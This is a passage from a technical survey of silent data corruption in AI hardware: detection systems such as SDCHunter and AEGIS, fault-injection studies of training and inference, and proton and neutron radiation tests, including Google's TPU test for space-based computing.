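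2. Wherever one group of layers passes its results to the next, it computes a fingerprint, a short number derived from all the values. A mismatch between the halves means that one of the two replicas is faulty. If it isn't clear which, a third copy on spare machines settles the matter.
3. Engineers remove the faulty replica's machines and resume training, within an hour of isolating them.
4. Offline, SDCHunter replays the faulty step on the suspect replica and a healthy one with fingerprints for every layer. The first mismatch identifies the GPU, again in under an hour.

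Checking every operation from the start would make the replay take almost eight times as long, while checking only what GPUs send to one another slows it by about 4%. The extra checks can also hide the defect. On two of the defective GPUs, they changed the timing enough that errors became less frequent.

An earlier ByteDance method tested groups of machines instead of comparing their intermediate results. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, give an example with 24 machines, numbered from 0. The first replay uses groups of four consecutive machines. The second groups machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 6. If the group 12 to 15 fails in the first replay and the group 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails in the second, machine 13, the only one in both groups, is defective. The method needs only two rounds, but the defect has to cause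 a visible failure in both. In one case where the error would not recur reliably, finding the machine took more than eight hours of stress testing.

By the time Zheng and colleagues submitted their paper, SDCHunter had found 40 defective GPUs. They report that it detected 100% of the known cases, but the percentages they give for rival methods fit a total of 40, so the known cases appear to be only those SDCHunter found, leaving out any it missed. In a separate test with injected errors, where the researchers knew the right answer, it detected 91%. A short replay could also easily miss the rarest defects.

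### Checking a multiplication with sums

SDCHunter is used only after someone has noticed a problem. AEGIS, which Lei and colleagues built, checks calculations during training. One of its methods is a checksum based on the same idea as the extra row of column sums that Liu and colleagues describe. Engineers also call this approach algorithm-based fault tolerance.

Let $A$ and $B$ be two tables of numbers, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones. Multiplying a table by $\mathbf{1}$ adds up each of its rows. For any $A$ and $B$ that fit together,

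$$(AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1}).$$

The row sums of the product can therefore be worked out in two ways, and only one of them uses the product itself. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $AB$ add up to 41 and 93. Multiplying $A$ by the row sums of $B$, which are 11 and 15, gives the same totals, $1\times11+2\times15=41$ and $3\times11+4\times15=93$. Now suppose a defective GPU puts 54 in the bottom right corner of $AB$ instead of 50. The second row then adds up to 97, but multiplying $A$ by the row sums of $B$ still gives 93. The mismatch shows that something went wrong in the second row.

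The check takes little computation because it avoids a second full multiplication. For tables with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, the standard method of computing $AB$ takes $n^3$ multiplications, but multiplying $A$ by a single column takes only $n^2$. When $n$ is 4,096, that is 4,096 times fewer. The check misses errors that cancel out within a row.

Rounding is the main difficulty. Between 256 and 512, bfloat16 can represent only even numbers. If the correct entries in a row are 257 and 261, a healthy GPU stores 256 and 260. The stored row adds up to 516, but the other route, calculated exactly, gives 518. A real error of 2 would produce the same mismatch. Tables in practice have thousands of entries per row, so even on a healthy GPU rounding can produce mismatches large enough to hide many real errors.

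AEGIS avoids most of this noise by computing its checksum before rounding. When a GPU multiplies bfloat16 tables, it normally keeps the running totals in float32 and rounds them to bfloat16 only at the end. AEGIS uses the float32 totals, which in the example are still 257 and 261. Lei and colleagues tested the difference by injecting errors of known size. Checksums from the float32 totals detected nearly all errors as small as the ordinary float32 rounding noise. Checksums from the rounded bfloat16 results matched that detection rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. In production, the bfloat16 version did not locate any incidents.

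### AEGIS: sense first, verify later

Even with better checksums, a mismatch suggests an error but doesn't prove one, and immediately repeating every suspicious calculation would slow training. AEGIS therefore runs only a quick check straight after a calculation. If the mismatch exceeds a threshold, AEGIS saves the most suspicious row of the result and the data needed to recompute that row. It recomputes the row later, while the GPU is waiting for data from other GPUs, and reports an incident only if the new result differs from the old one.

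The threshold adapts to noise. It rises after a suspicious result, for example by doubling, and falls after a quiet period. This limits the number of recalculations, though a burst of real errors would also raise the threshold.

A further check uses work that the training program repeats anyway. To save memory, many programs discard activations after passing the data through the layers, then recalculate them when computing the gradients. The two versions should be identical, so AEGIS takes a fingerprint of each and compares them. This works for operations that have no convenient checksum, such as normalization. The comparison detected 12 of the 18 incidents, and checksums and related warnings detected the other six. AEGIS applied checksums to only a sample of calculations to save time, so these counts don't show that checksums are the weaker method. Comparing two runs on one GPU misses any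 defect that produces exactly the same wrong answer twice, because the fingerprints match.

With all its checks switched on, AEGIS slowed training by about 2% on average. Sampling reduced this to 0.86% in production. Running every operation twice adds more overhead. It was 3% to 14% in *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, even though the system hid much of the extra work in idle time and in the recalculations that training already includes.

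### One incident in eight days on 10,000 GPUs

In 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs, which uses 240,000 GPU-hours a day, would have one about every eight days. Ordinary interruptions were nearly 40 times as frequent in Meta's Llama 3 run, at one per 50,700 GPU-hours.

The rate fell during the deployment. If the two halves had equal numbers of GPU-hours, the figures are:

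| Part of the deployment | Incidents | GPU-hours per incident | Interval on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 13 | 1.3 million | 6 days |
| Second half | 5 | 3.5 million | 15 days |
| Whole | 18 | 1.9 million | 8 days |

Lei and colleagues attribute the fall to the removal of defective GPUs. This is plausible, because some GPUs caused more than one incident. The numbers are small, though, and ageing could raise the rate again.

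Only three of the 18 incidents led to a visible failure, such as an undefined loss. The other 15 might have gone unnoticed without AEGIS, so counts based on interruptions, such as Meta's six, could be far too low. Other checks, including replays of whole training tasks, found one more defective GPU, whose error had occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover.

AEGIS also warns when one replica's checksums differ greatly from those of the others, but these warnings are less reliable than its confirmed reports. Of 21 warnings, 11 came from GPUs with reproducible defects, six came from a single GPU that passed offline tests, and three occurred early in training, when unusual values are common.

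### Why estimates of stress tests differ

Data centres usually look for defective GPUs with stress tests, programs that run demanding calculations with known answers. Estimates of how well these work differ widely, even within ByteDance:

| Source | Test | Defective hardware found |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Nvidia's diagnostic tool | 70% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Hardware diagnostic tools | 30% |
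| Zheng and colleagues | GPU-Burn, a general stress test | 20% |
| Zheng and colleagues | PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs likely to reveal errors | 37.5% |
| Lei and colleagues | Manufacturer's diagnostic tests | 2 of 8 machines |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because a test that finds 70% of defective machines would find two or fewer out of eight only about 1% of the time.

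Lei and colleagues suggest that earlier screening explains the low detection rate, since all eight of their machines had passed strict stress tests before joining the cluster. Suppose a delivery contains 100 defective GPUs and a test finds 70 of them. The other 30 go into service. If a second round of the same test finds eight of those, its detection rate has dropped from 70% to 27%, although the test is no worse than before.

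ByteDance's count of defective GPUs may also have affected these figures. Nobody knows how many defective GPUs a cluster contains, so researchers can only calculate the share of known defects that a test finds. The 70% figure is from 2025, when ByteDance may have had fewer other ways to discover defects. Any defects that all of its methods missed would be left out of the total, making the test look more effective. For GPUs already in service, the lower figures are probably the better guide.

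### What the errors do to the model

Field studies measure how often corruption happens but rarely its effect on the finished model, because engineers stop the job and go back to a checkpoint. Ma and colleagues let training continue on 15 defective servers that had failed Amazon's tests. They paired each with a healthy server and trained the same model on both, with the order of operations fixed, so any difference between the two came from the defect.

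They measured the damage at three levels:

- **Single calculations.** After each block of a layer, the researchers compared the results and overwrote the defective server's values with the correct ones, so that errors could not accumulate. Twelve servers made errors. On the worst, 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong on average. On one other server, some values were wrong by a factor of more than a hundred billion.
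- **Gradients.** Here they let errors spread through a whole training step and corrected the weights afterwards. The error in the gradient was never more than 5.1% of the gradient's size.
- **Whole training runs.** Without any correction, the loss stayed almost identical to that on the healthy servers, while the weights drifted steadily away.

A small disturbance seems to be enough to make training settle on different weights, but the resulting model can be equally good, so the drift is not necessarily harmful. One server made no errors until step 450, after which its weights drifted quickly. Most servers drifted at similar speeds even though some made far more errors than others.

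The researchers checked this by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on a particular task) for six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most models from defective servers did about as well as those from healthy ones, and their answers differed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training examples. But on one question set, the loss spiked on several servers. It recovered on most of them. On one server, the spike came near the end of training, and the final model answered no questions correctly, compared with 91% on the healthy server.

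These results come from single servers and fairly short runs. In a large cluster, the output of many healthy GPUs would dilute some errors, but corrupted values can spread to every replica.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) of the Technical University of Berlin instead used a healthy GPU and flipped chosen bits in the inputs of its matrix multiplications, so they could control where and how often errors occurred. In their first experiment, only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. Flips in the highest exponent bit produced undefined values.

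The stage of the calculation mattered too. Errors in the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, usually had little lasting effect. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, could raise the gradient's size from about 2 to as much as $10^{19}$. Training programs normally shrink any gradient above a set limit, and this safeguard prevented most of the damage. But if the gradient's size becomes infinite, the limit divided by that size is zero, so the program multiplies the gradient by zero and discards everything learned in that step. In a cluster, that could waste a step's work on thousands of GPUs, though the researchers tested only one GPU.

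Frequency made a large difference. The researchers trained a model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps and injected errors at different rates:

| Share of steps with an error | Final loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

As in Amazon's experiments, the weights changed even when the loss did not. *TrainSDC* (2026) adds that the size of the first disturbance does not reliably predict the harm, because some large errors fade while others bias later updates.

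Altenbernd and colleagues also tested a remedy, a program that repeated the latest training step whenever the size of the weight updates suddenly jumped. In models with up to 1.3 billion weights, this brought the loss back to the level of a run without errors and added about 1% to the training time. But they switched the fault off during the repeat, and a GPU with a lasting defect could miscalculate again.

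### Lasting defects and random flips

How long real defects last therefore matters. Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected was reproducible on the same GPU, after anywhere from seconds to days. In one case, they traced the errors to a single unit of the chip, which failed only when it ran a particular matrix instruction. The wrong values appeared in groups of four at regular intervals across the result. Another GPU passed all offline tests after a restart, but the same memory fault returned a month later.

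This pattern could have arisen because researchers confirm a defect by reproducing the error, which they can't do when a particle strike caused it. That objection applies to the 23 GPUs in the other ByteDance study, which had to fail repeatedly to count as defective. It is weaker for AEGIS, whose comparisons can catch an error that happens only once. If random flips had been common in the calculations it covered, AEGIS should have recorded some incidents that never recurred.

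Most injection studies assume random, transient flips. Flipping one bit and seeing the loss recover doesn't show that training can tolerate a GPU that makes errors for months. Altenbernd and colleagues come closer to testing this by repeating the same flip, but they chose the bits and the rates themselves. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) makes the related criticism that software fault-injection tools have used hypothetical patterns of damage.

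In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), from Nvidia and two universities, injected lasting defects instead. They simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 GPU and recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong results. Then, in 7,664 training runs of two small language models, they reproduced the patterns that escaped the chip's own protection. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which they treated as defective.

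Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a model as good as one trained without faults. Of the rest, some crashed or had repeated loss spikes from which they never recovered. In others, the loss rose slowly with no obvious sign of trouble, or looked normal while the weights drifted. An experiment with a single transient flip would have shown only the mildest outcome, a spike followed by recovery.

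As in the Berlin experiments, rare errors did little harm. A defect that struck in up to 1% of steps had no clear effect, but quality began to suffer at 5%. The two studies differ on gradients, however. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the gradients of the weights hardly mattered, partly because the program averaged them with the correct gradients from 15 healthy GPUs. The Berlin team had only one GPU, so there were no correct gradients to average with the faulty ones.

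The number format changed the type of failure. These are the results for the smaller model, which has 124 million weights:

| Format | Same quality as without faults | Finished with changed quality | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 72% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| bfloat16 | 67% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| 8-bit floating point | 58% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

The 8-bit format looks worst for finishing a training run but best for avoiding unnoticed damage to the model, because nearly every harmful fault ended in a crash.

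All these experiments used transformers, so they don't show whether another architecture would tolerate defective chips better. A fair test would be difficult because a state-space model on the same defective GPU would use different operations and produce different values, and might never trigger the defect. If it did better for that reason, the result might not hold on other defective chips. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison on many defective GPUs, and Amazon could lend its researchers only 15 servers before repairing them and returning them to service.

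## AI chips under radiation, and how well software imitates real faults

Researchers who study defective chips have to wait for chips to go wrong, but they can cause random, transient errors in a healthy chip with a particle accelerator. Lasting defects caused most of the known damage in ByteDance's data centres. Random errors matter much more in orbit, where chips lack the atmosphere's protection from most incoming particles.

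Google hopes to run AI in space through Project Suncatcher, which would put the company's own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), on groups of solar-powered satellites that exchange data by laser. Space engineers often use chips hardened against radiation, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for affordable AI computing because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. Google therefore needed to know whether an ordinary data-centre chip would survive. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) reports the first published radiation test of such a chip.

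### Google's proton test

The team took a Trillium TPU and its host server to a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis, and aimed a beam of 67-million-electronvolt protons at them. The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package. It came from below because the large heatsink on top would have blocked it. The protons first crossed a smaller heatsink and the circuit board, so they reached the chip with less energy. During the exposure, the TPU ran memory tests, calculation tests and a transformer.

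Radiation harms chips in two ways. It slowly builds up charge in their insulating layers, and a single particle can immediately flip a bit or upset a calculation. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rads. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that chips in the planned orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, would receive 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission.

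High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was the first part affected by accumulated dose, and its tests began to show irregularities after 2,000 rad, about 13 years' worth of exposure. All the other tests still ran correctly at the highest dose, 15,000 rad, or a century's worth, although only one chip received that much.

For single strikes the order was different. The last column here applies the estimate of 150 rad a year to the measured doses:

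| Event | Average dose per event | Expected events a year in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error in a transformer workload | 17 rad | 8.8 |
| HBM error that ECC detects but cannot repair | 44 rad | 3.4 |
| Host crash or reboot from a memory fault | 400 rad | 0.4 |
| Host crash or reboot from a processor fault | 450 rad | 0.3 |
| TPU system crash | 5,000 rad | 0.03 |

Most silent errors came from the TPU's calculating circuits and the small, fast memory beside them. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* suggests handling single strikes with ECC or with procedures that detect errors and recover from them. ECC doesn't cover the calculating circuits, which would need something like ByteDance's checksums.

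Google concluded that the silent error rate is probably acceptable for inference. At one inference per second, it comes to roughly one error in 3 million inferences. If each inference took ten seconds, it would be about one in 300,000.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effects on training need further study. A job on 10,000 such chips would have a silent error about every six minutes. ByteDance's monitoring found one incident per eight days at that scale, nearly 2,000 times less often, though it checked only part of the work. At the six-minute rate, about one training step in 18 would contain an error if each step took 20 seconds. That is close to the 5% at which Nvidia's simulated defects began to harm quality, though 10,000 chips would dilute each error far more than Nvidia's 16 did.

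### From an error count to a failure rate

A chip receives a year's orbital dose in 75 minutes at the lowest intensity Google used, about 2 rad a minute, and in nine seconds at the highest.

Researchers test chips meant for use on the ground with beams of neutrons, which cosmic rays produce naturally in the atmosphere. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes beams that delivered about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre every second, compared with a natural rate of 13 per hour at sea level. One hour in the beam therefore equals about 110,000 years at sea level. The program under test must be short enough that two particles rarely disturb the same run, since that would almost never happen in normal use. The experimenters kept errors below one per 1,000 runs.

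To turn a beam result into a failure rate, researchers first divide the number of errors $N$ by the fluence $\Phi$, the number of particles that passed through each square centimetre:

$$\sigma = \frac{N}{\Phi}.$$

*Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) describes the result, the cross-section $\sigma$, as the area of the circuit where a hit would produce an error. Multiplying this area by the number of particles expected per square centimetre per year gives the expected errors per year.

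Google's HBM errors can serve as an example. The team counted 203 errors that ECC could not repair, with an average of 44 rad per error, or about 8,900 rad in all. One rad corresponded to 7.9 million protons per square centimetre, so

$$\Phi = 203 \times 44 \times 7.9\times10^{6} \approx 7.1\times10^{10}\ \text{protons/cm}^2,$$

$$\sigma = \frac{203}{7.1\times10^{10}} \approx 2.9\times10^{-9}\ \text{cm}^2.$$

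In orbit, 150 rad a year corresponds to about $1.2\times10^{9}$ protons per square centimetre. Multiplying that by $\sigma$ gives 3.4 errors a year for each chip, or one every 107 days. In the unit engineers often use for such rates, FIT (failures per billion hours of operation), this is about 389,000.

A beam test that records 203 errors has a 95% margin of about 14% either way from chance alone. If it records two, the 95% range for the true average is 0.24 to 7.2 errors, a thirtyfold spread. Testing few chips adds to the uncertainty. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) still had wide error bars after more than 15 hours of exposure, which it attributes to having only one GPU in the beam.

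The conversion also assumes that the beam resembles the environment where the chip will work. The neutron beams match the natural range of energies fairly closely. Google's proton beam matches conditions in orbit less closely, because the orbit also has galactic cosmic rays. A fast proton also usually deposits less energy than a slow one, so one rad in orbit may come from a different number of particles than one rad in the beam.

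### The prototype in orbit

A Google satellite now in orbit could check these estimates. *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit* (Beals, 2026) announced its launch on October 1, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Google's Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 on a TPU in orbit* (2026), the satellite carries four TPUs and had run Gemma 4, an open language model, on one of them by the end of October. Radiation tests of the chips were to follow.

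Those tests may take a long time to yield much data on silent errors. The satellite can power only one TPU at a time, for about 20 minutes at a stretch. If the chips behave as they did in the beam, a silent error should occur once in 41 days of running time, which is about 3,000 such stretches. At ten stretches a day, the first error would come after ten months on average. If the true rate is much higher than expected, the prototype could reveal that fairly soon, but confirming the expected rate would take either years or additional satellites.

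### Wrong answers with no alarm

A smaller proton test shows how a silent error can appear to a system's operators. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) tested a programmable chip, whose internal wiring depends on a configuration file. The chip ran ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on ten pictures of vehicles and animals, in blocks of 100 classifications.

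In one block, the first 61 answers were correct and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird. The answers kept arriving at the usual speed, and the system log, power readings and a limited memory test showed nothing unusual. The wrong answers stopped only because the experiment reloaded the chip's configuration and the model after every block.

Memon and colleagues count these 39 wrong answers as one event, since one corrupted state probably caused them all. Counting them separately would have hidden how long the fault lasted and made the failure rate depend on how often the experimenters reloaded the chip. During the whole test, one other episode of wrong answers occurred, and the work stopped seven times. Restarting the program fixed two of those stops, while the others needed a reboot, a reset or a power cycle.

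All nine events occurred in runs where a wider beam also covered the board's main memory, which had no ECC. Earlier runs with a narrower beam aimed at the chip produced none. The memory could well be the cause, but the board had also absorbed more radiation by the time of the wider-beam runs. Beam tests produce real faults in realistic proportions, but they don't show where a particular failure began.

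### Where to put the fault

To follow a fault from its origin, researchers have to place it themselves. They can do so at several levels, from a detailed model of the circuits up to the numbers in the neural network:

| Level | What the experiment represents | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle beam | Real strikes on real hardware | Scarce beam time, and a board to expose | Where the fault began |
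| Circuit or register simulation | A flipped bit inside a detailed model of the chip | Far slower than the chip itself | Parts of the chip that the model leaves out or gets wrong |
| GPU instruction | A wrong value in a register, the small store an instruction reads from | Thousands of runs on a real GPU | Faults in parts that no instruction names, such as the scheduler |
| Weights or activations | A wrong number in the neural network | Low, on almost any computer | Most crashes, and data sent to the wrong address |

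Beam testing is limited mainly by beam time. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) needed about 42 hours even for a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Circuit simulation needs no beam time, but it does require the chip's design. Nvidia has simulated its own H100, but outsiders often have to simulate old GPUs because manufacturers keep the newest designs secret. Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues argue in *ENFOR-SA* (2026) that accurate results require a model of the chip's registers and logic, which they acknowledge makes testing much slower.

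Researchers can combine levels to get around some of these limits. Suppose that faults of type $i$ occur at a rate $\lambda_i$ and that each has a probability $P_i$ of causing a failure. The overall failure rate is then

$$\lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i P_i.$$

A beam experiment on short test programs can measure the rates $\lambda_i$, and software injection into the complete neural network can estimate the probabilities $P_i$. Software injection alone cannot predict how often a system will fail, because it does not provide the rates.

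*Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* (Roquet, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, 2024) used this approach before Google published its TPU test. The study covered 12 vision transformers on two generations of Nvidia GPU, with more than 70 hours of neutron beam exposure and more than 600 hours of software simulation. Simulating the chips in detail could have taken years. At the neutron flux in the 2022 study, 70 hours of exposure would equal nearly 8 million years at sea level.

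### Flipping bits in GPU instructions

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, applied the instruction-level method to language models. They tested two sizes each of GPT2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3, ranging from 124 million to 3.2 billion weights, on an Nvidia A100 GPU. Their program first recorded which instructions the GPU executed. Then, in each run, it picked an instruction at random and flipped one bit in a register that the instruction was about to read.

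On average, one flip spoiled 21.7% of runs, either by crashing the program or by changing at least one token of the output. Eight flips spoiled 85.6%. If each flip had an independent 21.7% chance of doing so, the expected figure for eight would be

$$1-(1-0.217)^8 = 85.9\%.$$

The match is very close, so the flips seem to act separately. There is little sign that one error makes a model more vulnerable to the next.

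Crashes were far more common than silent errors. In a set of 3,000 single-flip runs on each model, Chai and colleagues found 200 silent errors. About 20% of flips caused a crash, while about 1% caused a silent error if the 200 is the total for all six models. More than 90% of the crashes involved an invalid memory address, register or instruction input. An experiment that changes only weights or activations would miss nearly all of these, because the addresses would still be correct.

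It would also miss some of the silent errors. Of the 200, 89% came from wrong numbers and 11% from wrong addresses. In one example, the GPU calculated a value correctly but stored it in the wrong place.

Which bit flipped mattered much more for silent errors than for crashes. Flips in the top exponent bit caused silent errors in 23.4% of runs on GPT2 and 24.2% on Llama 3.2, while flips in the low-order bits did so in under 1%. But flipping even the lowest bit, which barely changes a floating-point number, caused a crash in 26.4% of runs, probably because registers also hold addresses, and changing the last bit of an address can make it invalid. Protecting only the top exponent bits would therefore prevent many silent errors but few crashes.

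### Ranking architectures and predicting failures

Fault injection at different levels can also identify different parts of a neural network as weak. Chai and colleagues found that errors in the normalization layers rarely reached the output, while errors in the final layer, which scores the possible next tokens, reached it most often. When Bhaduri and colleagues flipped bits in the stored weights of vision transformers, the normalization layers were among the most sensitive parts. The two studies used different models, but they also injected different kinds of faults, and a wrong weight lasts much longer than a wrong register value.

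The balance between crashes and silent errors varies even more. Chai and colleagues saw nearly 20 crashes for each silent error. In Google's beam test, silent errors were about twice as frequent as crashes and detected memory errors combined. A crash rate from injection on one chip is therefore a poor guide to the crash rate on another. The difference doesn't show that the injection was wrong, because one study used a GPU and the other a TPU.

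Chai and colleagues also tried an estimate that needs less computation. They measured how often flips in each type of instruction caused a failure, then averaged these rates, weighted by how often a model used each type. The estimate followed the same trend across models as the direct injections but was generally too high. The difference was under 7% for GPT2 and 29.3% for the larger Qwen3 model. Both the estimate and the direct measurements rely on faults injected into instructions, so comparing them doesn't show how well either matches the effects of real radiation.

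An error of this size can reverse the ranking of two models with similar failure rates. Suppose that model A actually fails after 20% of faults and model B after 22%. If the estimate is 29% too high for A and 7% too high for B, A will appear to fail after 25.8% of faults and B after 23.5%, so B will look safer. If A's true rate were 10%, A would still rank as safer.

Fault injection that takes little compute is therefore good enough for ranking architectures when the gap between them is much larger than the difference in the method's error from one to another. This is most plausible for models that use the same number format and similar operations on the same chip, and less plausible for a transformer and a state-space model, which may send very different instructions to the GPU. Even among transformers, Chai and colleagues found that GPT2 crashed more often because of out-of-range addresses,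 while Llama and Qwen crashed more often because of out-of-range registers, perhaps because their software combines more operations into one.

How reliability is measured can matter as much as the level at which faults are injected. The larger model in each of the three families had a lower overall share of spoiled runs than the smaller one. But when Chai and colleagues tested each pair on six tasks, the larger model was more reliable in only 7 of 18 comparisons. These tests used single examples or passages because running whole datasets would have taken too long, so some of the reversals could come from the choice of text.

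Running time can also change the ranking. Chai and colleagues injected the same number of faults into every run, but under real radiation a longer run collects more faults. Suppose one model takes one second per answer and fails after 20% of faults, while another takes four seconds and fails after 10%. The injection experiment would rank the second model as safer, but under radiation on the same chip, it would receive about four times as many faults per answer and be about twice as likely to fail on each answer.

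## Random bit flips in language models and agents

Most of the harmful flips Chai and colleagues made in GPU instructions crashed the program. Researchers who want to study silent errors in language models usually flip bits in the weights or activations instead, which also lets them choose where and when each fault occurs. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) introduced a tool for this, LLMFI, and used it on three open models from Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google, with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights. The models performed 13 tasks, ranging from answering multiple-choice questions to writing programs.

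### Reading the prompt, the first token and the rest

A language model processes the whole prompt at once, then writes its answer one token at a time. In the first stage, called prefill, every layer saves some numbers about each token in the key-value (KV) cache so that later steps don't have to process the prompt again. The model then produces its first output token. In the next stage, called decode, it repeatedly uses the cache and the token it has just written to produce the next one.

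LLMFI can place a fault in any of these stages. Huang and colleagues ran ten trials for every question, flipping one random bit of a float16 number in each trial. A computation fault changes an activation just after a layer calculates it, while a memory fault changes a weight, which stays wrong for the rest of the answer. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so any difference from the fault-free "golden run" came from the flip.

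The table gives the average loss of accuracy across the three models on yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and programming tasks (HumanEval).

| Stage and fault | BoolQ | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, computation | 0.90 points | 0.83 points | 2.26 points |
| Prefill, memory | 1.67 | 1.93 | 4.21 |
| First token, computation | 4.25 | 1.25 | 3.95 |
| First token, memory | 0.59 | 2.20 | 5.01 |
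| Decode, computation | 0 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Decode, memory | 0 | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The largest average losses were 4.25 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 points on generative tasks. Some individual models lost more, such as Google's Gemma, which lost 5.31 points on HumanEval, a sixth of its fault-free score.

On BoolQ, the first token is the answer, so a fault in a later token can't change it. A computation fault at the first token is the most dangerous because it acts directly on the answer. A wrong weight has less effect at that point because the model is processing only one token, but when the model generates a long program, the same weight keeps causing errors in every later token.

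The first token matters less if faults strike at random times. On HumanEval, a computation fault during the first token reduces accuracy nine times as much as one during decoding, when the later tokens are generated. But if an answer has 200 tokens and each takes equally long, about 200 times as many faults will strike during decoding. In *FT2*, a study of how to protect language models, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider first-token faults marginal for this reason, and because the ones they injected did little harm.

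Some later tokens also matter more than others. Huang and colleagues took one mathematics problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth decoding step. The answer nearly always stayed correct, except at two steps, where accuracy fell by up to 10%. They suspect that steps like these produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as a number in a calculation.

If a model already does badly on a test, a small drop in its score after bit flips doesn't show that it tolerates faults well. On two multilingual tests, the models had low scores before any flips, close to chance in some languages, and the flips made hardly any measurable difference.

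### One wrong weight or one wrong result

Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, made more than 13 million injections and found that memory faults did more damage than computation faults. The reason lies in how errors spread through matrix multiplication. Yang, in *Characterizing and Enhancing the Resilience of Generative Large Language Models*, illustrates this with small tables of numbers, and an even smaller example is enough. Let each row of the first table hold the activations for one token, and let the second table hold the weights:

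$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&2\\5&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the next layer multiplies this result by $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$. The two kinds of fault then lead to different results:

| | After the first layer | After the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | (5, 2) and (5, 1) | (7, 3) and (6, 4) |
| The weight 0 becomes 100 | (5, **102**) and (5, **301**) | (**107**, **−97**) and (**306**, **−296**) |
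| The result 2 becomes 102 | (5, **102**) and (5, 1) | (**107**, **−97**) and (6, 4) |

A bit flip in a weight corrupts a whole column of the layer's output, and so affects every token. If the flip is in a computed result instead, it initially affects only one token's row, but self-attention, which combines information from different tokens, can later spread the error to others.

Sun and colleagues measured an average loss of 2.28% of the fault-free score. The largest loss was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K under memory faults. Huang and colleagues instead report losses in percentage points. Gemma's loss of 5.31 points on HumanEval equals 16.5% of its fault-free score.

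The two studies also used different fault models. Because ECC repairs single flips in memory, Sun and colleagues always flipped two bits in the same weight. Two random flips in a 16-bit number include the top exponent bit one time in eight, twice as often as one flip does. Huang and colleagues also tested double flips, on Microsoft's Phi. Its average accuracy over the 13 tasks was 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one flip in a weight and 61.9% with two. The second flip more than doubled the drop in accuracy, from 1.6 to 3.6 points, though they describe it as making the model slightly less resilient.

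Sun and colleagues sorted the wrong answers to GSM8K into distorted ones, such as a long row of exclamation marks, and subtly wrong ones. Yang gives an example of the subtle kind. In the problem, Raymond was born six years before Samantha, who is now 31. The faulty model calculated Raymond's age as 31 − 6 = 25 instead of 31 + 6 = 37. Its later steps were correct and its English was fluent, but this error made the final answer wrong.

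Memory faults distorted 13.28% of outputs, compared with about 1% for computation faults. Flips in the top exponent bit caused the largest share of distorted outputs. One of the two flips hit that bit in 12.5% of trials, so it could account for nearly all of the distortion.

These results are less precise than the number of injections suggests. For most tests, Sun and colleagues used a standard selection of only 100 questions, with 1,000 injections for each multiple-choice or mathematics question. This gives an accurate average for those 100 questions, but a different 100 could easily give a different average.

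### Which layers are weak

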